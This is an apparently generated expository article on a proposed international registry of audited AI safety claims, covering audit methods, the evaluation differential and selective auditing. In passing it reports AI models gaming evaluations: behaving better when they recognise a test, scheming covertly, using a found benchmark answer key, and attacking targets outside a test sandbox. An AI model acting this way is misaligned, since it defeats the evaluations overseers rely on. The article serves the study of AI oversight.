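# A shared international registry of audited AI safety claims, and the problem of selective auditing

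## Safety claims, audits and the idea of a shared registry

A claim registry is a proposed public list of the safety claims that AI developers make about their systems. Each claim would have an identifier and a status, so that anyone could look up whether someone independent of the developer had checked it, who they were, and how much of it they confirmed. In *The Evaluation Differential* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues proposed that AI safety institutes in several countries maintain the registry together. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States. The registry is meant as a partial answer to selective auditing, in which someone chooses which claims to check based on how convenient the results are likely to be.

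Developers publish many of their safety claims in system cards, the documents they release with models to report tests and safety conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports in its opening overview that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour here includes deleting a user's cloud data without asking, or switching off a monitoring system. OpenAI gives a comparison and a sample size but names no auditor, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether anyone outside the company has examined the tasks, the flags or the count.

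Much later in the card, OpenAI explains that it took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models write a new last turn for each conversation. A language model simulated the tools, and OpenAI's automated monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above, against 73 of Sol's. OpenAI therefore designed the simulation, supplied the grader and reported the score. The card also describes work by two outside bodies, UK AISI and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests models for deception), but they tested other behaviour. Somebody may have rerun the whole Codex test without OpenAI mentioning it, but a reader has nowhere to look that up.

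### What counts as a claim, and what counts as an audit

From here on, a safety claim means a developer's statement about how safe a system is, specific enough to be true or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets a stricter test for claims about agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user. Before an audit starts, someone has to specify four things: the policy the agent should follow, including its version; the actions and period the claim covers; the records the auditor needs, and who writes them; and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies none of them. A claim that every attachment the agent emailed outside the firm in March complied with a particular policy can pass if the records and the rule are also specified. Even then, the auditor may have to return a verdict of undecidable because a necessary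 record is missing.

Claims in the system cards of 2026 vary considerably by this standard. The Codex claim does fairly well because OpenAI describes the tasks, the grader and the severity scale. By contrast, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is roughly the risk that the model itself acts against what its developers or users intend. To check this claim, an auditor would first need to know where Anthropic draws the line between "very low" and "low", and what evidence would move a model across it.

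An audit is a check of a claim against stated criteria and evidence by a party independent of the developer. OpenAI's simulation was the developer's own test, so it was not an audit. UK AISI's testing of Astra was independent, but it did not audit the Codex claim because it set out to measure something else. UK AISI put the model in simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside them. Astra did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These results bear on OpenAI's broader statement that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but they are not evidence for or against the figures of 34 and 73.

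*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's claims look unjustified, including the claim that Astra cannot conceal its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The essay is outside criticism based on the published card, whereas an auditor would also ask OpenAI for the transcripts.

People also confuse audits with certificates. A certificate is a document attesting that a system met some standard, and it may be issued without an audit. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, give the example of a certificate that a language model's scientific references are 99% accurate. In their scheme, a regulator could let the developer compute the underlying score, and someone who saw only the certificate would not know who had computed it.

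Selective auditing can happen even if every audit is honest. Suppose a developer publishes thirty safety claims and invites an institute to check only the five it feels surest about, and all five hold up. The developer can then truthfully advertise an independent audit, and a customer who doesn't know that the other twenty-five claims weren't checked may assume that all thirty were. An institute might also be selective, avoiding claims it expects to fail because it depends on the developer for access.

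### Lists of models, of auditors and of claims

Most earlier proposals for AI registers would list models or systems rather than safety claims. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep databases of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Developers would register a model before releasing it and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments could fine developers that failed to comply a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses using frontier models would have to verify that the models were registered. The argument rests partly on an analogy with other industries. American regulators keep registers of drugs, food facilities and medical devices, and the European Union keeps one of chemicals, but governments have to rely on whatever information AI developers volunteer.

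The proposed entry covers the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security arrangements, and the results of any evaluations the developer ran. The evaluation results come closest to a registry of audited safety claims, but they would go into the database as the developer reported them. McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep the burden on companies low, so they ruled out mandatory standards and asked mostly for information that already exists. They also wanted the register to be "pragmatically confidential", which means a government would learn which models exist and what their developers found, but the public might learn very little.

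Buckley and colleagues come closer to a shared claim registry. They first posted their proposal in 2023. A later version, which discusses events of late 2025, describes a federation in which each jurisdiction's AI office keeps its own register. A global foundation would maintain the common data format and the system for issuing identifiers, much as finance already does for company identification codes. The same AI system could then appear under one number in several national registers, with different disclosures in each depending on local law. The registers would list results for measures from a standard catalogue. Software, trusted third parties, the AI office or the developer itself could compute these results.

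Unlike Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal, that design prevents a developer from steering the assessors toward its strongest results, because an AI office decides in advance which measures are mandatory. Its drawback is that the register omits any claim outside the catalogue. The Codex comparison would be unlikely to become a standard measure because it rests on OpenAI's internal tasks and OpenAI's own monitor, and a reader of such a register would not see it.

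A third kind of register lists the auditors who are fit to do the checking. Someone could find Astra in a list of models and Apollo Research in a list of auditors without learning whether anyone had checked the Codex claim. The claim needs its own entry to show that.

### From verifiable claims to a registry

The idea behind such an entry goes back at least to April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The paper argued that AI companies had adopted many ethics principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company's conduct matched its statements. It contrasted this with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions around its manufacture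 and give little weight to the manufacturer's publicity.

The report has ten recommendations. The first is that a coalition of interested parties set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party auditing, so that developers would no longer be the only ones assessing their own claims. Others include sharing information about AI incidents, paying people who find flaws, and giving academics enough computing power to test industry's claims. A public list of claims with their audit status is not among the ten. Brundage and colleagues also cautioned that verification would not be enough by itself, partly because some important claims cannot be verified. In a registry, claims that nobody knows how to test and claims that someone has deliberately avoided testing would both be listed as unaudited, and readers could not tell them apart unless the entries gave a reason.

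By the start of 2026 the discussion had moved on to practical questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a report on third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, cites a 2025 proposal for "audit cards", which would put AI evaluations in context, and a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model reports.

Vishwarupe and colleagues came to the registry through a different problem. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that developers make broader safety claims from such tests than the tests justify, and they specify an audit method whose main product is a restricted claim, the narrower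 statement that the evidence does support. OpenAI's Codex result shows what such a claim might include. OpenAI notes in the body of the card that the simulation is more useful as a signal about risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety outside it. It also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, against 2.8% for Sol. A restricted claim would include those qualifications, whereas the sentence in the overview only refers readers to the Alignment section.

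The paper discusses the registry in a few sentences. A passage on system cards introduces it as a "natural extension" of the audit method. Each claim in a card would receive a unique identifier, linked to what the developer measured, how it scored the results, and whether an audit had restricted the claim. The next paragraph, on regulators, suggests as a future step that institutes in several jurisdictions maintain a registry together, which would produce comparable records of "which safety claims have been audited, with what restrictions, by which institution". The conclusion lists the registry among the tasks that come after the most urgent one, a first real audit with a frontier laboratory.

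The paper's closing ethics statement lists three possible misuses of its method. The first is selective auditing, in which someone applies the method to "claims that are convenient to restrict while leaving inconvenient claims unaudited". (The other two are borrowing the vocabulary of restricted claims to look rigorous, and training a model against the published audit procedure.) According to the statement, the registry "partially addresses" selective application by making the population of audited claims visible to readers, but none of the protections is complete. The statement doesn't identify who might audit selectively, but a developer could welcome a small restriction on a minor claim because it makes the rest of the card look well examined.

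These passages are also inconsistent in an important way. In the first, every claim in a system card gets an identifier, whether or not it is audited. In the ethics statement, the registry shows the population of *audited* claims. For the developer with thirty claims and five audits, a list of audited claims would have five entries, just as it would if the developer had made only five claims. Readers could find the difference by counting the claims in the card, but the registry was supposed to spare them that work. The registry can expose selective auditing only if it includes the unaudited claims. Somebody would then have to decide where one claim in a two-hundred-page document ends and the next begins, and the paper does not specify who.

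The registry's purposes are clearer than the details of how it would run. Its basic purpose is to show people what someone has checked. Vishwarupe and colleagues have in mind users, organisations that buy AI systems, regulators who approve them, and members of the public who never see a system card but are affected by decisions that rest on one. A second purpose is comparison across countries. If UK AISI and CAISI both examined Astra, entries in a common format would let a reader see whether they had tested the same claim about the same version. Comparable records would not make the audits equally good, since two institutes could make different assumptions about ordinary use and reach different restrictions in good faith.

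The remaining purpose is to let later audits revise a claim without rewriting the whole safety report. OpenAI has already amended the Astra card twice since publication. On 9 September it added limitations to the card's discussion of alignment, and on 22 September it corrected health-benchmark figures that had come from a misconfigured test. It logged both changes at the top of the card. But the Codex claim also appears in a shorter document, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, and a correction to one document does not automatically reach the other, a problem that using one identifier for both copies would fix.

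Some claims also depend on other claims. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic cites its earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and reports that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. If an audit later narrowed the Fable 5 assessment, anyone relying on the Opus 5 card would want to know. Links between registry entries could alert them, though the 2026 paper does not describe such links.

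As of October 2026, the registry appears to exist only as a proposal. A limited search of research preprints found no institute that had adopted it, no pilot and no published reply. The search did not cover news reports or the institutes' own announcements, where a small pilot would probably appear first.

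## What a registry entry would record

A registry entry would store the result of an audit, so the audit method would determine most of its fields. Vishwarupe and colleagues' method, TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), is designed for models that may recognise a test. An auditor starts with a claim that the developer has already published and the test results behind it, and ends with a restricted claim.

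### From a sentence in a system card to a measurement

The auditor first copies the developer's claim word for word and then restates it as a measurement. This means choosing a property, such as the share of runs in which the model deceives its user, and a rule for scoring each run. The auditor also records the model version, the source of the evidence, the kind of use the claim covers, and whether a higher score means more or less risk.

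An entry would also record the claim's logical form. "The model can write working exploit code" is an existence claim, and one verified success establishes it. "The model deceives users in 5% of conversations" is a prevalence claim. A bound is a claim that the rate in ordinary use is no higher (or no lower) than the rate in the test, and a threshold claim is a claim that the rate in ordinary use is on the safe side of a fixed line. The Codex comparison in OpenAI's Astra card fits none of these forms neatly, because it is about the ratio between two models' rates. An auditor would probably have to treat it as two prevalence claims and audit the older model as well.

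Next, the auditor defines two sets of conditions. Test-like conditions resemble the original evaluation, and deployment-like conditions resemble ordinary use. The tasks should match across the two sets, but the instructions, message format, available tools and any small details that could identify the set should differ. To check that the sets are different, the auditor asks people to sort samples without telling them which set each came from. A language model sorts the same samples as a cross-check. The auditor then lists the features, or cues, that revealed which set the samples came from.

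If people sort the samples well, the sets differ in ways that humans can see. If they do no better than chance, the case for the split is weaker, though a model might still detect features that people miss. Where ordinary use varies a lot, the auditor should build several versions of the deployment-like conditions and check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. An auditor who cannot build a defensible version has to stop.

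The auditor then gathers what evidence their access allows. This may include the model's behaviour, its statements that it seems to be in a test, signs inside the network that it recognises a test, and its sensitivity to particular cues. Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first because safety claims are about what a model does, and an outsider with ordinary paid access can measure that. Looking inside the network usually requires the developer's help. A model's remarks about being tested are easy to find but are weak evidence, because training can remove them without changing the behaviour.

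The auditor then replays the same tasks on the same model version in deployment-like conditions, scores them by the same rule, and compares the results. Removing the cues one at a time shows which ones affect the results. Replays use a lot of computing power, so most audits would cover only a sample of the original tasks, and the auditor has to report what fraction.

The comparison in this step needs a score from each set of conditions, but the replay instructions cover only the deployment-like conditions. An auditor who followed the instructions literally could accept the developer's test score without checking it. In the Codex case, nobody would then have recounted the 34 and 73 severe flags. An entry should therefore also record whether the auditor re-ran the original test.

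### The evaluation differential

The replay produces two averages. P_T is the average score in test-like conditions, and P_D is the average in deployment-like conditions. The evaluation differential, or ED, is the gap between them:

ED = P_T − P_D

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case about scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims that neither the developer nor the user set. A developer finds that its model schemes in 5% of test runs and claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence indicates that ED is about −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when it recognises a test. Then P_D = P_T − ED = 5 − (−20) = 25%, which is 15 points above the claimed maximum. Any ED below −5 points would make the claim false.

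An auditor who has measured P_D directly could compare 25% with 10% without calculating ED. ED is more useful when the evidence about ordinary use is indirect, such as an experiment that estimates how much a model's awareness of a test lowers its score. ED also depends on consistent scoring. If an automated grader is more lenient with samples that look like tests, part of the measured gap comes from the grader.

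To compare different properties, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. If each run in the example counts as either scheming or not scheming, the result is about −0.6. They also recommend publishing the raw figure, which is sensible because "20 points worse in ordinary use" is more useful to a regulator than −0.6.

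Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a single score averaged over test-like and deployment-like conditions cannot reveal ED. Suppose half the runs are test-like and half are deployment-like, and scores range from 0 to 1. Model A scores 1 in every test-like run and 0 in every deployment-like run, while Model B scores ½ in every run. Both models average ½, but ED is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. More runs would not help, because ED depends on both P_T and P_D, and the average combines them into one number. The proof is mathematically simple, but it shows that a registry entry has to give P_T and P_D separately, or state that P_D is missing.

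For rare behaviour, a tiny differential can matter. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, about 0.06% of Astra's turns and 0.13% of Sol's were flagged. If moving from the simulation to ordinary use raised Astra's rate by 0.07 percentage points more than it raised Sol's, Astra's advantage would disappear. To detect a difference that small, an auditor would need to replay tens of thousands of tasks on each model, so an entry that reported "no differential found" after a few hundred would be nearly useless. Entries should therefore include the sample size and margin of error.

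### Four possible outcomes

The auditor's last job is to restrict the claim, and TRACE has four possible outcomes. A claim is stable if it holds within the conditions the auditor observed. For example, a model that wrote a working exploit in a test can write one, whatever ED turns out to be, but the test doesn't show how often it would do so for ordinary users. An upper bound can also be stable if the testers tried to provoke the bad behaviour, since the rate in ordinary use should then be no higher.

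In a degraded claim, the evidence usually no longer supports a precise rate. If the auditor knows only that the test score is too low, "5%" becomes "at least 5%". In an inverted claim, as in the scheming example, the test score meets the threshold but the rate in ordinary use does not. The restricted claim then covers only the test conditions.

A claim is undetermined when the auditor cannot estimate ED. Sometimes the auditor only needs more access or money. In other cases the tested task has no counterpart in ordinary use, so a bigger budget would not help. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the auditor to state which problem applies and what evidence would resolve it.

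The same test result can support one claim better than another. After Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key to the BrowseComp benchmark, Vishwarupe and colleagues treated its score as stable evidence of what the model could do on that benchmark, but as degraded evidence of how well it would research questions for ordinary users. A registry with one entry per test would obscure this difference, which is a good argument for one entry per claim.

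### A specimen entry

The paper's fullest example is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to this work after the fact, using public reports. The table below rearranges their walkthrough as a registry entry. "Blank in public" marks a field where, they say, nobody has published what an auditor would need. "Not in the walkthrough" marks a detail they leave out, though OpenAI's own publication may contain it.

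| Field | Entry | State of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | After training, the scheming rate is at or below some ceiling, and the reduction carries over to ordinary use | Paraphrase; exact wording not in the walkthrough |
| Property | Rate of scheming behaviour; lower is safer | Filled |
| Ceiling | None in a form that an auditor could use | Blank in public |
| Model version | None | Not in the walkthrough |
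| Test-like conditions | Multi-step scenarios that invite covert action | Filled in outline |
| Deployment-like conditions | None | Blank in public |
| Evidence | After training, models reasoned more about being in a test. Suppressing that reasoning raised covert behaviour, and introducing it lowered covert behaviour | Direction filled; rates not in the walkthrough |
| ED | No estimate | Blank in public |
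| Coverage | No replay in deployment-like conditions | Blank in public |
| Outcome | "Structural ED-inversion risk" | Filled, but not one of the four outcomes |
| Restricted claim | Training reduced covert actions in the reported tests. Awareness of the test accounts for at least part of the reduction, so the tests alone cannot establish a lasting reduction in ordinary use | Filled |
| Auditor | No independent audit; Vishwarupe and colleagues reviewed public documents | Blank in public |

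Without a ceiling on the rate of covert behaviour, the auditor could not tell whether the claim passed, even with a precise figure for ordinary use. The experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested lowers its measured rate of covert behaviour. If ordinary use lacks the cues that prompt this awareness, the rate there is probably closer to the higher one measured when the experimenters suppressed that awareness. But those runs were still tests, and they differed from ordinary use in many other ways.

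The outcome is also awkward to record. "Structural ED-inversion risk" is a reasonable description of the evidence, but an auditor who applied the four definitions strictly would have to write "undetermined", since nobody has estimated ED. The paper labels another case, on destructive coding, "candidate ED-inverted". If two institutes invented their own labels like this, readers couldn't compare their entries, so a shared registry would need a closed list of outcomes and a separate space for comments.

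Two of the other fields could mislead readers. In the claim field, Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the claim that the reduction carries over to ordinary use as implicit, so OpenAI might reply that it never made it. A link to the exact sentence under audit would prevent that argument. In the auditor field, readers might see Apollo Research, which is independent of OpenAI, and assume that it had audited the claim, when it had helped to produce the evidence. The entry should have one field for whoever ran the tests and another for whoever checked them afterwards.

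Vishwarupe and colleagues consider it a small step from existing practice to a full TRACE report, because the laboratory had already measured the property with and without awareness of the test. That seems optimistic, since the deployment-like replay is still missing, and it is the part of the method that requires the most resources and is most open to dispute.

### How far to trust the auditor

Under TRACE, the auditor reports which kinds of evidence were available, but TRACE has no overall grade for how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades thoroughness using four assurance levels. At the lowest level, limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can send prompts to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch some safeguards off, but sees only a few internal documents and accepts most of the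 company's statements without checking them. Moderate assurance takes months or longer. The auditor reads test logs and records of decisions, interviews staff across the company, and re-runs a sample of the developer's own evaluations.

High assurance means an engagement of several years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything. At the top level, very high assurance, several teams with no shared dependencies monitor the company continuously, inspect its hardware and make unannounced visits. These measures are meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described limited assurance as already achievable and expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year. It expected the upper two levels no earlier than 2027, and only with significant investment. Its rough cost estimates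 are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and up to several million dollars a year for the highest two.

For selective auditing, the step from limited to moderate assurance matters most. Moderate assurance is the lowest level at which the auditor should be able to detect that a developer has selected only its favourable evaluations. The auditor also starts to verify at this level that the audited model is the one customers receive. Two entries might both read "claim confirmed" even though one auditor had seen the internal logs and the other had relied on a written statement.

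However, the levels describe whole engagements with a company, and an auditor may spend months inside a firm but look at some claims only briefly. If every claim in a system card inherited the level of the overall audit, the registry would overstate the assurance behind most of them. Each claim's level should reflect the work done to check that claim. On this scale, the specimen entry falls below limited assurance, because Vishwarupe and colleagues had no special access.

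### When a finding lapses

Reports under TRACE must include the model version and the date of access, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a replay is valid only for the version tested. They do not specify when a registry should stop displaying a result as current. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and that it lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

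The evidence is against relying on a fixed expiry date, though one would be simpler. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after the September 2025 round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Under a rule like New York City's, which lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, these audits would have remained valid for most or all of the period in which the models changed or were withdrawn.

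The same study gives a reason to keep lapsed entries. The successor models shared their predecessors' preference for elite universities, though its size and form differed. An auditor can therefore use an old finding to decide where to look in the next model, even when the original numbers no longer hold. A lapsed entry could stay in the registry, clearly labelled as lapsed and linked to the entry for the new version.

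Automatic expiry works only if somebody notices that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered version identifiers of some kind, and five documented a way to pin a fixed snapshot. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's safety documents. The study used public documentation and standard access, so the companies may well keep better records internally, but a registry's readers would have the same access as the researchers. For now, the version field would largely record developers' claims that outsiders could not verify.

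Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in a model's capabilities, a drift in its behaviour, or the replacement of a component should be able to trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. A registry could suspend an entry after any of the same events. It could also schedule regular retests to catch unannounced changes, as *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends for safety checks on services that a provider can replace without notice. Another useful field, from *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, would record whether anyone has reproduced the result since the provider's last update.

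### When the records cannot settle the claim

The four TRACE outcomes suit claims about how often a model does something. Developers also claim that their systems always follow a rule, and the method of Zhao et al. suits those claims better. Its possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable. In their teaching example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor narrows this to emails with attachments sent in March, and requires that a person approved the recipient and file beforehand through a separate authorisation server.

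One email reached a press address after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but the server had no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. The firm had lost the hour of the server log that covered another email. The auditor cannot call that email a violation, because an approval may have existed. The verdict on it is therefore undecidable, and the report identifies the missing log.

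Supporting the claim is much harder than contradicting it, because the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records, and the agent's own log cannot provide it. Zhao et al. cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which an agent's software kept a log about itself, with cryptographic protection against later edits. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the cryptographic protection exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. An entry should therefore list who wrote the records as well as what they contain.

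An "undecidable" verdict would also be useful in a registry when missing records prevent auditors from checking a claim. If the registry listed the claim as "not confirmed", a developer that had lost its logs would look the same as one that had broken its promise. If the registry left the claim out, developers could avoid a bad result by losing their logs. An "undecidable" verdict would distinguish the claim from one that nobody had tried to check, and the missing record would give the developer something specific to fix.

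### Which fields the public should see

Publishing all this detail carries serious risks. Some tests contain dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons, and others would reveal trade secrets. A developer could also study a public list of cues and train its model to behave well whenever they are absent, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. To manage this trade-off, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose graduated disclosure, in which auditors publish the general method but withhold some of the probes, and replace the probes over time, though they do not claim that this solves the problem.

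*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors work in secure environments where the developer cannot watch the tests, and that developers promise not to keep test questions or train on them. Auditors could plant marker text in their questions to detect later whether a model had been trained on them. The developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would see a summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions.

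The four researchers who proposed the registry have also worked out a more detailed scheme for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim in a paper, its scope, its uncertainties and the materials needed to check it. Authors would also request one of three disclosure tiers for each claim.

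In the public tier, authors release enough for anyone to re-run the test. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel examines the sensitive material and publishes a statement on whether it supports the claim. The last tier is for material that authors cannot show even to a panel. They may still mention a claim based on this material as background, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

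An invented example in the paper shows how the controlled tier could work. A study tests a model on 2,400 secret prompts and claims that it stays below a threshold for helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope and publishes three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a calibration sample, nobody tested the model as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test. The entry tells readers a good deal about the claim without revealing the prompts.

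A registry could divide its fields in much the same way. It could publish the claim, the model version, the outcome, the auditor, the assurance level, the date and the share of tasks replayed, while the auditor keeps the prompts, the held-back cues and the raw transcripts. This answers most of the secrecy objection as it applies to selective auditing, because readers do not need the test questions to find out whether anyone has checked a claim. Judging the quality of the audit is harder without them, so readers would have to rely on the assurance level and the auditor's reputation.

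The conference scheme might not transfer easily, though. In their NeurIPS paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues limit the pilot to five papers per cycle and expect each to take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, whereas a single system card can contain dozens of claims. A conference can also reject authors who refuse to cooperate. A developer can publish a system card whenever it likes, and unless a law gave the registry more power, the most it could do would be to mark the claim as one that nobody outside the company had been able to examine. (How a registry should list unaudited claims, and which institutes could keep the entries, are separate questions.)

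### Who decides what ordinary use looks like

Whoever writes the deployment-like conditions has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose the developer writes them for the earlier model, which schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of ordinary use. The developer removes the obvious benchmark formatting but leaves in some feature that lets the model distinguish tests from ordinary use, so it schemes in only 6% of these runs. ED is then −1 point, well short of the −5 that would invalidate the claim. The auditor leaves the 10% ceiling in place, and the entry is wrong even though every field is filled in.

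This can happen even if the developer is honest, since its engineers may not know which features the model responds to. The blind sorting exercise offers some protection, because the auditor should be suspicious if people cannot tell the developer's "ordinary" samples from its tests. But the samples might look different to people and still share the one cue the model responds to. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that an audit under conditions set by the developer alone could end up authorising whatever the developer was already prepared to authorise.

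Outside auditors cannot easily do the job alone either, because the developer holds the records of how people use the system. OpenAI built its Codex simulation from its own employees' past tasks, which no outsider could have collected. It would probably work best for the developer to supply a broad sample of real use, with privacy protections, and for the auditor to choose from it and write the conditions. Organisations that use the system could add samples of their own use. A hospital knows what its staff ask a model to do, and those tasks may produce a different ED from a software company's.

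Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for conditions that others can contest, for disclosure of how much of the test the auditor replayed, and for independent auditors or user institutions to take part. They do not explain who would settle a dispute. A registry could at least make the dispute visible by recording who wrote each set of conditions, the ED under each, and whether anyone objected. If the scheming claim passed under the developer's conditions and failed under the hospital's, the entry should show both results, and the hospital would know which to use.

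## Theory: what a missing audit tells a reader

A registry can expose selective auditing only if it lists unaudited claims as well as audited ones. The fullest version that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe would list every claim in a system card, but developers also make safety claims in blog posts and sales material. A developer could keep a doubtful claim out of the registry by moving it from the card to its website. So the registry needs a rule for which documents it covers before it needs one for which claims to list. The simplest rule would cover anything the developer publishes under its own name about a model that customers can use.

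### Who would enter the unaudited claims

Someone then has to list the claims in those documents. The developer could do this with the least work, because its staff know which test each sentence is based on. In the conference scheme for NeurIPS, authors likewise submit their own claim inventories. However, the developer also has the most to gain from leaving a claim out or combining three awkward claims into one vague entry.

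The registry's own staff would have less reason to do that, and they could treat every company alike. They could start with the four requirements of Zhao et al. and mark the entry for any sentence that doesn't meet them "too vague to audit". The work would be slow, though, and developers would argue about individual entries. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in other fields, cites a discouraging example from restaurants, where compliance notices were a poor guide to food safety and inspectors spent so much effort on the accuracy of the notices that they had less for the hazards.

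Members of the public could also report claims that are missing from the list. Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice useful things. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they cite other evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about street conditions. A list that relied on the public would probably cover claims about coding agents, which programmers use every day, much better than claims about software that screens benefit applicants.

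A mixture seems best. The developer files a list of claims when it releases the model. Staff check the list against a random sample of pages from the published documents, so nobody has to read every card in full, and anyone can propose a missing claim. If staff find four unlisted claims in twenty pages of a two-hundred-page card, they can estimate that the list omits about forty of the card's claims and return it to the developer.

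### What a pass means when the developer chose the test

Suppose a developer publishes 20 safety claims and knows which 6 are false. It invites an institute to audit 5 of the true ones. The audits are honest, and all 5 claims correctly pass. Now 6 of the 15 unaudited claims (40%) are false, compared with 6 of the original 20 (30%). An unaudited claim is therefore more likely to be false than a claim picked at random from the full list, even though every audit result was positive.

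Now suppose that the institute draws the 5 claims at random. The chance that all of them are true is

(14/20) × (13/19) × (12/18) × (11/17) × (10/16) ≈ 0.13

So the institute would find at least one false claim about 87% of the time. Five passes in five audits are therefore fairly strong evidence about the whole list if the institute drew the claims at random, but almost no evidence about the other fifteen if the developer chose them. An entry should record who chose the claim for audit and by what rule, because readers can't work this out from the result.

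The example assumes that the developer knows which of its claims are false. Often it won't, but a rough idea is enough to improve its odds. Suppose its engineers can sort the claims into ten they feel sure about, one of which is false, and ten they doubt, five of which are false. If they pick five from the first group without investigating further, all five will pass half the time, compared with 13% of the time if the five were drawn at random from all twenty.

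A developer could commission private audits of all 20 claims and publish only the 14 that passed, and the public would see a perfect record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a company and its evaluators might disclose a review, from publishing a detailed report to not revealing that the review took place. To prevent this kind of selection, the registry would have to open an entry's audit record when the auditor is hired. An audit that began in March and had no result by December would then be visible.

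Even random audits can miss false claims. If 8 of the 20 claims were false, five random audits would all pass about 5% of the time. If 6 were false, the institute would need to audit 7 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim.

### Why silence might bring everything into the open

A well-known argument in economics holds that the developer's trick should fail if readers can see the whole list. Grossman (1981) explained it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number. The seller may not lie but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a careful customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is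 no label, the customer concludes that the box is empty. Since customers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the exact number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal but not misreport them. In one version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. But if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. A registry that lists unaudited claims would give readers a way to detect withholding.

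In the example, a sceptical reader of the full list treats all 15 unaudited claims as false. But 9 of them are true, so the developer has a reason to get those 9 audited. Once it has, only the 6 false claims remain unaudited, and the reader is right to treat every unaudited claim as false.

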